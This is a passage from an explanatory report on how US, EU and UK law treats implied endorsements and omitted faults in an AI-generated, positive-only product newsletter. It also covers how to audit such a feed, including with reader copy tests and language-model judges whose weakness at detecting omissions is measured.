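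On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The letters warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but Forster explains that they were based on consumers' complaints and were not formal findings. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* lists review suppression among the forbidden practices.

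That same month, the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate reviews, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to DLA Piper, the new order found that the company is not responsible for such reviews. This helps suppliers of language models, but not publishers that use them to write their own items.

LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) describes two 2026 cases under the rule: a complaint that the federal government and Illinois filed in May against Premium Home Service, and a recent settlement with TruHeight.

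The newest case is the closest to Fashion Nova. On 24 November 2026, the FTC sued three companies in the Shein fashion group and announced a $100 million settlement. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), the FTC alleges that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words, while lower-rated reviews with the same words went through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. The FTC also alleges that Shein suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned items, while presenting its reviews as an accurate reflection of buyers' opinions.

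Most of the case is about late deliveries, customer service and the origin of cotton, so the $100 million was not all for filtering reviews. The settlement still needed a court's approval at the start of December. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that Shein admits no liability and told the Associated Press it disagrees with aspects of the FTC's account.

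The alleged filter on returns would favour positive opinions without anyone judging their tone, because people who return a product are more likely to be unhappy with it. A product feed that drops items shops have withdrawn from sale works in a similar way.

Timing can also distort reviews. The FTC accused the review platform Sitejabber of inflating its clients' ratings with ratings collected at the point of sale, before customers had received anything. Some clients then published answers to the question "Why did you choose the [product] today?" as product reviews. If any of the Orrin's 70 reviews were collected this way, "Buyers praise the slim spout" might describe people who had seen the spout only in a photograph.

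### When a link counts as an endorsement

US securities law explicitly covers implied endorsement. A listed company that links to an article about itself on another site may be held responsible for the article's statements as though it had made them. In *Use of Electronic Media* (2000), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described two ways this can happen. One is entanglement, where the company was involved in preparing the article, and the other is adoption, where it has "explicitly or implicitly endorsed or approved" the content.

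To decide whether a company has adopted material it links to, the SEC considers what the company says about the link, what the surrounding page implies, whether investors might be confused about who wrote the material, and how the company presents it, including whether it links selectively. If plenty of information on a subject is available and the linked material isn't representative of it, creating and keeping the link could be an endorsement. A company may also appear to be controlling the flow of information to investors if it adds and removes links depending on what the other sites say about it.

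In *Commission Guidance on the Use of Company Web Sites* (2008), the SEC asks whether the context of a company's link and the linked material together create a reasonable inference that the company approves of the material. It encourages companies to explain why they have included a link, especially when the choice is highly selective. A link to an article full of praise for management needs more explanation than a link to a general industry site. Notices that tell visitors they are leaving the company's site can reduce confusion, but the SEC does not accept a disclaimer alone as protection from liability. A company can also be liable if it links to material that it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, is materially false or misleading.

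Suppose Orrin is a listed company and its investor page links to a dozen cheerful items about the kettle, including the one in *New for the Home*, and to none of the complaints. Orrin may have adopted all 12 as its own statements. Even if it has, investors who sue for fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The FTC does not have to show this under Section 5.

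The doctrine doesn't apply to the newsletter's links to kettle shops, because the newsletter isn't informing investors about its own shares. The reasoning is still useful to the newsletter's operator. A link to a favourable magazine test suggests less approval if the page explains why the link is there and also links to the unfavourable tests.

### Misleading omissions in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers both what traders say and what they leave out. Under Article 6, a practice can mislead through its overall presentation even if its information is correct, a rule close to the American net impression standard. Article 7 applies when a trader omits material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information in unclear wording also counts as an omission,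 as does failing to disclose a commercial purpose that isn't clear from the context.

Article 7 takes account of limits on space and of any other steps the trader took to provide the information. This does little to excuse the original Orrin item, because the shorter rewrite had room to mention the lid.

A 2019 amendment requires a trader that gives access to consumer reviews to explain whether and how it checks that they come from people who bought or used the product. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair now includes misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products. The amendment's preamble gives the example of publishing only positive reviews and deleting the negative ones. Because the practice is on the list, an authority doesn't have to prove that it changed anyone's decision.

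The UK replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Act keeps a similar test for misleading omissions but is more specific about reviews. In all circumstances, it bans traders from publishing consumer reviews, or information derived from them, in a misleading way. This includes withholding negative reviews while publishing positive ones, or giving positive reviews more prominence.

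That extension could make a British edition of *New for the Home* riskier than the American one. "Buyers praise the slim spout" is information derived from reviews, and the newsletter left out the nine complaints. The US rule covers only reviews on a site that collects them. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, can also fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

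Both regimes apply to traders and commercial practices, and it isn't always clear when a publication qualifies. In *RLvS* (2013), the free German paper *Good News* had printed sponsored articles without the advertisement label that German press law required. The EU's Court of Justice held that the directive could not be relied on against the publisher in those circumstances, because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and not the paper itself. National press law could still require the label. The UK Act expressly covers promoting another trader's product, so a British publisher has less room for this argument.

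### The newsletter with no commercial ties

Suppose *New for the Home* gets its funding from a charity, carries no advertisements and earns nothing from shops. In the US, the First Amendment would then protect it strongly. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because choosing what to print is part of editorial judgement. A US regulator therefore probably could not order the newsletter to cover the 140 products it dropped, or to mention the Orrin's lid.

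The protection has limits. If the charity attracts subscribers by promising that "we test every product", the FTC could treat that claim about its own newsletter as advertising, at least if subscribers pay. Buyers may also be able to sue. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that the publisher had taken reasonable steps to examine the product. But the magazine had advertised the shoes and lent them its seal, so a court would have to extend that case considerably to cover a newsletter that only sounds enthusiastic.

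The law is less certain about how far editorial freedom covers choices that software makes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling and arranging other people's speech as expressive. But in a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that is still true when a platform's owners leave the judgement to an AI tool. *New for the Home* has a fairly good answer, since a person chose the threshold and the sources and wrote the instructions. An operator who only told a model to "find good things" would have a weaker one. A written selection policy could therefore help in court as well as in the newsroom.

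### The newsletter that earns commission

A commission creates a duty to disclose, even if the wording of the items stays the same. One example in the FTC's guides is a coffee lover who reviews coffee makers independently but receives part of the price when readers buy through her links. This commission is a material connection, and she must disclose it clearly and conspicuously in the reviews because it could affect how much weight readers give them. *New for the Home* has the same duty to disclose its commission.

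Disclosing the commission doesn't settle whether the FTC can also object to the missing lid. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, but a profit motive alone doesn't make speech commercial. Otherwise, everything in a for-profit newspaper would be commercial speech. In *Bolger v. Youngs* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a condom maker's informational pamphlets were commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to specific products and were sent for an economic motive. The Orrin item refers to one product, gives its price and earns money from a link. It is debatable whether the item is an advertisement, but an operator would be wise to assume that it is, since ranking sites are already liable for deceptive rankings under the FTC's guides.

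It is also unsettled what the operator "knew". In another FTC example, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study and hides a better one that found no effect. The company is liable for her claim that the product works, but she isn't, because she had no reason to know it was deceptive. A newsletter that relied on a maker's false noise figure might use the same defence. It would struggle to do so over the lid, because its own software had read the nine complaints. No person at the newsletter had seen them, though, and there is little law on whether a company knows what its software read and discarded. An operator might be tempted to keep no log of dropped products, so that nobody could prove what the software had read. But the FTC's standard for endorsers includes what they should have known, so an operator who chose not to look would have a weak argument that it couldn't have known.

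### The newsletter that a seller owns

If Orrin owns *New for the Home*, the newsletter's items about Orrin's kettle are Orrin's own advertising. Orrin needs evidence for every express or implied claim in them, and editorial freedom won't protect a misleading item. The main danger is that subscribers think the newsletter is independent. In one of the FTC's examples, a trampoline manufacturer runs a review site in the name of an apparently independent institute. The site is deceptive because it isn't independent, even though it also covers competitors' trampolines.

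Section 465.6 of the Consumer Review Rule now prohibits a business from materially misrepresenting that a site or organisation it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. The FTC's staff explain that if the site expressly claims to be independent, a notice naming the owner cannot cure the false claim. If the site only implies independence, a notice may or may not be enough, depending on the net impression. Ownership alone is not an offence, so a media company can publish independent critics' reviews of films from a studio it owns.

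Nobody at *New for the Home* exercises that kind of independent judgement. Its title and mixture of brands suggest a neutral survey, and if the rule drops the Halden kettle while the Orrin is praised warmly, the owner benefits from both the omission and the praise. Naming Orrin as the publisher at the bottom of the page would probably not be enough. Calling the newsletter *New from Orrin* and covering only Orrin's products would remove the false impression of independence, but the item about the kettle would still have to mention the lid.

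## Checking a feed for endorsements it does not mean to give

The operator of *New for the Home* could adopt a sound written policy and still publish implied endorsements, because software doesn't always do what a policy describes. In an audit, the operator compares what the software does with the policy, then tests what readers believe. It makes sense to start with the logs, since reading them takes almost no effort, and leave the reader test until last.

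### Finding the rule the software follows

The auditor should pick 100 products at random from the log, apply the written rule to each by hand, and note every case where the software decided differently. Several mismatches of the same kind usually indicate an unwritten rule, like the link requirement that excluded the Pell mop.

The next step is to calculate the pass rate. The overall figure reveals little about quality, but splitting it by type of source can be revealing. The typical month might look like this:

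| Source texts | Examined | Published | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker only | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| Buyers or press as well | 130 | 20 | 15% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The 70 products that nobody independent has written about are almost four times as likely to get into the feed as the others. If there were 100 products of each kind next month, the pass rate would rise to 36 per cent without any product being better. The auditor should also split the pass rate by number of reviews. Calandrino points out that a business that presses customers for honest reviews can falsely seem more popular than its competitors, to algorithms as well as to people.

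A language model that rates products may also react to wording even when the facts are the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on decisions in fields such as health and finance, giving the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The advice changed in 32.4 per cent of cases, though nearly always to or from "uncertain" and rarely from yes to no. An auditor can test the selection rule for this by submitting the Orrin kettle's texts twice, once with "nine of 70 buyers said the lid sticks" and once with "61 of 70 buyers did not complain about the lid". If only the second version passes, the rule is responding to wording. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues reduced such changes from 34 to 7 per cent by putting the odds into a standard form, so it may help to convert all complaint counts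 to one form before the model rates them.

### Rating products blind

To test whether the rule separates good products from poor ones, the auditor can draw 50 published and 50 rejected products at random from a year ago, since buyers have now had time to discover faults. The sample must include products that shops have since withdrawn, because faults may be the reason they were withdrawn.

Two raters then judge each product separately, using its specifications, price, test reports, recalls and a year of buyers' reviews. They shouldn't know whether the newsletter featured the product. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product (2026)* found that people's ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. A rater who knows that the newsletter featured a kettle may similarly expect it to be good and rate it more favorably.

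If the rule works as well as it did in the earlier example, the raters should find about 33 of the 50 published products good, and 14 of the 50 rejected ones. That is a difference of 38 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 20 to 56. If they instead find 25 and 23 good, the difference is only four points, with an interval of −16 to 24. The rule might still have some merit, but the operator would have no good evidence that the published products are better than the rejected ones.

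### Comparing items with their sources

For the 50 published products, the auditor also compares each item with the texts the software had when writing it. The auditor can use a definition from *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection (2026)* to ask whether the item leaves out important facts that a reasonable reader would need to interpret its main claim fairly, "even if everything stated is technically true".

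Splitting the texts into single facts makes the answer more consistent. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) split answers based on left-, centre- and right-leaning political news articles into about 71,400 facts, identified those that only one side reported, and judged which of these slanted the story. A product auditor can list the facts in an item's sources, mark each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and tick those that appear in the item.

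Suppose the 50 items include 240 of the 600 favourable facts in their sources (40 per cent) and six of the 150 faults (4 per cent). A 60-word limit can't explain this gap, because a writer who ignored whether facts were flattering would drop both kinds at about the same rate. Counting only the favourable facts in each item would be less useful, because shortening the text lowers that count without making the selection fairer. Lai and colleagues found that four methods of reducing slant worked largely by making the answers shorter.

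Deciding which facts slant a text is partly a matter of opinion. Lai and colleagues' five annotators reached a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people should therefore mark the facts independently, and the auditor should report how often they agreed.

The auditor can also experiment on the software that writes the items. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact by changing only that fact in the source and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. More simply, an operator can change the Orrin's boiling time from seven minutes to two and regenerate the item several times. If the new versions keep saying "boils in two minutes" and the earlier ones never mentioned the seven minutes, the software is selecting facts because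 they are flattering.

Raters can check for raised tone by scoring each sentence of an item, and the source passage behind it, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Averaging over sentences avoids the flaw in VADER scores, which rise when a text contains more praise. A seven-point scale can also detect a change from "good" to "superb", which the framing-change fraction misses because both are positive.

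### Designing the reader test

Companies and regulators often disagree about what an advertisement implies. To find out, they use copy tests, in which people look at an advertisement and then answer questions about what it conveyed. In *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, part of a manual for US judges, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) explain how to design such surveys.

A copy test needs a control version, because people bring their own beliefs to an advertisement and sometimes guess. In an example from Diamond and colleagues, 40 per cent of people who see an advertisement believe a deceptive claim, compared with 8 per cent of those who see a version without the claim, so only the difference of 32 percentage points is due to the claim.

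*New for the Home* could recruit 300 people who buy household products and randomly give half of them a current issue and the other half a plain version. The plain version would keep the same products, order, photographs and "buy" buttons, but every item would be rewritten as the Orrin item was. A real issue is better than an imitation. After testing some food advertisements, the FTC cautioned that its fictitious, rather plain examples may have affected how people interpreted them. Long-standing subscribers are less suitable participants because beliefs they formed from earlier issues would appear in both groups and could hide the effect.

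The questions should start open and become narrower. Andrews and Maronick (1995), in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*, describe a dispute over whether advertisements implied that Lean Cuisine frozen meals were low in sodium. The judge gave less weight to the company's own survey partly because it didn't begin with open questions. The newsletter could ask:

1. What, if anything, does this newsletter say or suggest about the products in it?
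2. What, if anything, does it say or suggest about how the publisher chose them?
3. Does it say or suggest anything about whether the publisher tried the products? If so, what?
4. Which of these is closest to what the publisher says or suggests about the Orrin kettle: it recommends the kettle, it advises against it, it gives no opinion, or you don't know?

The order of the first three answers to the last question should vary from person to person. In a test of window advertisements, the FTC took the advertisement away before asking any questions and told people to say when they didn't know an answer instead of guessing. The newsletter can do the same.

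Diamond and colleagues report that people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which inflates results by about 10 per cent. "Does the publisher recommend this kettle, yes or no?" has this problem, though it would be easier to score. Smaller details can also lead people. In a dispute over a shampoo advertisement, a survey asked 900 women how many brands they had tried, and offered answers from "one" to "five or more". Each woman had tried only one, but 95 per cent said two or more. "How many of these products did the publisher test?" is leading in the same way, because it suggests that the answer isn't zero.

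The people who sort the open answers shouldn't know which version each reader saw, because sorting leaves room for wishful thinking. In a case about Tropicana orange juice, an opposing expert counted 43 per cent of respondents as saying that an advertisement portrayed the juice as fresh-squeezed, while the court counted no more than 15 per cent. Diamond and colleagues also recommend trying out the questions beforehand, usually on 25 to 75 people.

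### Working out the result

Suppose that 61 per cent of the 150 people who read the current issue say the publisher recommends the kettle, compared with 38 per cent of the 150 who read the plain version. The difference is 23 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 150 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 150) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

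The 95 per cent interval is 23 ± 1.96 × 5.6, or about 12 to 34 points. The warm wording and omitted faults therefore lead between one reader in eight and one in three to see a recommendation that they wouldn't see in the plain version. The operator now knows what the current wording implies and should switch to the plain wording.

The plain version may still imply a recommendation, since 38 per cent of its readers saw one. Some of them may have been guessing, but others may have taken inclusion itself as a recommendation. Comparing the two versions can't reveal that effect, because both contain the same selected products. A third group could read the plain version with the selection notice at the top. If far fewer than 38 per cent of them saw a recommendation, the notice would be worth printing.

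If the result had been 43 per cent against 38, the interval for the five-point difference would have been about −6 to 16 points. This would not show whether the wording had an effect or was safe, because the data would be compatible with both no effect and an effect of 16 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of five points, the newsletter would need about 1,500 readers for each version. The operator should decide before the test how large a difference would justify changing the wording, because it is tempting to dismiss an inconvenient result as too small afterwards.

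### Faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The software selects for publicity | The pass rate rises and falls with the number of press releases | Makers launch their best products in busy seasons |
| Items leave out criticism | 50 consecutive items mention no fault | The sources for those items contain no faults |
| The rule doesn't separate good products from poor ones | Raters judge rejected products to be as good as published ones | The raters had too little evidence |
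| Readers imagine tests that never happened | Readers overstate how much the publisher tested | Readers of the plain version overstate it just as much |
| An unwritten rule affects selection | Products with the same rating get different outcomes | The rule changed during the month |
| Praise tells readers nothing | Items about good and poor products have the same tone | The newsletter describes everything flatly |

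A run of 50 items that mention no faults is strong evidence that the newsletter rarely mentions them. If it mentioned a fault in even one item in ten, the chance of such a run would be about one in 200. If readers of both versions overestimate the testing equally, the wording isn't the cause, but the newsletter still needs a clearer notice.

### Using a language model as the auditor

Comparing 60 items with their sources every month is slow, so an operator will want a language model to do it. Models are good at rating tone. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences on a seven-point scale, and the ratings differed from the human average by only 0.37 points on average. But across their tests of sentiment and toxicity, changing the rating scale alone shifted the results by up to 0.93 points. To compare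 one month with the next, an operator should keep the same model, scale and instructions.

Models also do fairly well at judging slant in a whole text. In *Framing the Narrative (2026)*, a panel of models rated 95 per cent of 200 texts within one point of the human consensus. But its ratings fell on the same side of neutral as the consensus for only 80.5 per cent, so a model's judgement of a mildly favourable item is not very dependable.

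Models are better at identifying how an article sways readers than at finding the passages that do it. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six leading models on 50 news articles containing devices that exploit readers' biases, such as citing an authority in place of evidence. The models came close to human agreement on which devices an article contained. When they had to mark the passages, the best model scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two human annotators scored 0.50 against each other. The models often marked passages that only looked like one of the devices. A model checking a feed might similarly flag every quotation from a buyer, including the fair ones.

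Omission is the hardest fault for models to detect, and the most important one for a positive-only feed. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of accurate medical consultation notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then measured how often a model that had the transcript scored the flawed copy below the original. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight designs, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Asking the models to check for completeness, changing the wording and asking eight times did not make them usable on single notes.

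Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. This method detected 24.6 per cent of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7 per cent of the complete notes. A single prompt describing the same procedure detected 36.9 per cent, with false alarms on 6.2 per cent.

Suppose that 30 of a month's 60 items leave out a serious fault, and that the fact-by-fact method works as well on kettles as on medical notes. It would correctly flag about seven of the 30 and wrongly flag one of the others. Of the 52 items it passed, 23 (44 per cent) would still leave out a serious fault, compared with 50 per cent of all items before the check. Its warnings are therefore worth following up, but a pass is very weak evidence that an item hasn't left out a serious fault.

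Products may be easier to check than consultations, because their sources are often shorter. Fox and colleagues also ran most of their tests without letting the models reason at length, and a model from a different family did somewhat better on single notes. People miss many errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in draft messages to patients, though the doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

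The auditing model must also see the sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On a test of whether statements were supported by their sources, where guessing scores 0.5, the best model without the source scored 0.587 and the worst model with it scored 0.775. About a tenth of the source, the part closest to the claims, accounted for almost all of the benefit. Supplying only that part is unsuitable for finding omissions, because the complaints about the Orrin's lid aren't close to anything in the original item.

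Software can also be trained to recognize which facts matter. Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a program on summaries written by doctors to predict which sentences in a patient's records belonged in a summary and flag those that were missing. The program predicted this better than a language model that had only been given instructions. A newsletter without an archive of human-written summaries could list the faults that consumer magazines usually test for in kettles and check every item against that list.

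Before relying on an automated auditor, the operator should measure how well it works on the newsletter's own items. The operator can take 40 items that mention a serious fault, delete the mention from a copy of each, and mix the copies with the originals. If the auditor flags only ten of the altered copies, it has missed 30, and a person still has to read the items it passes.
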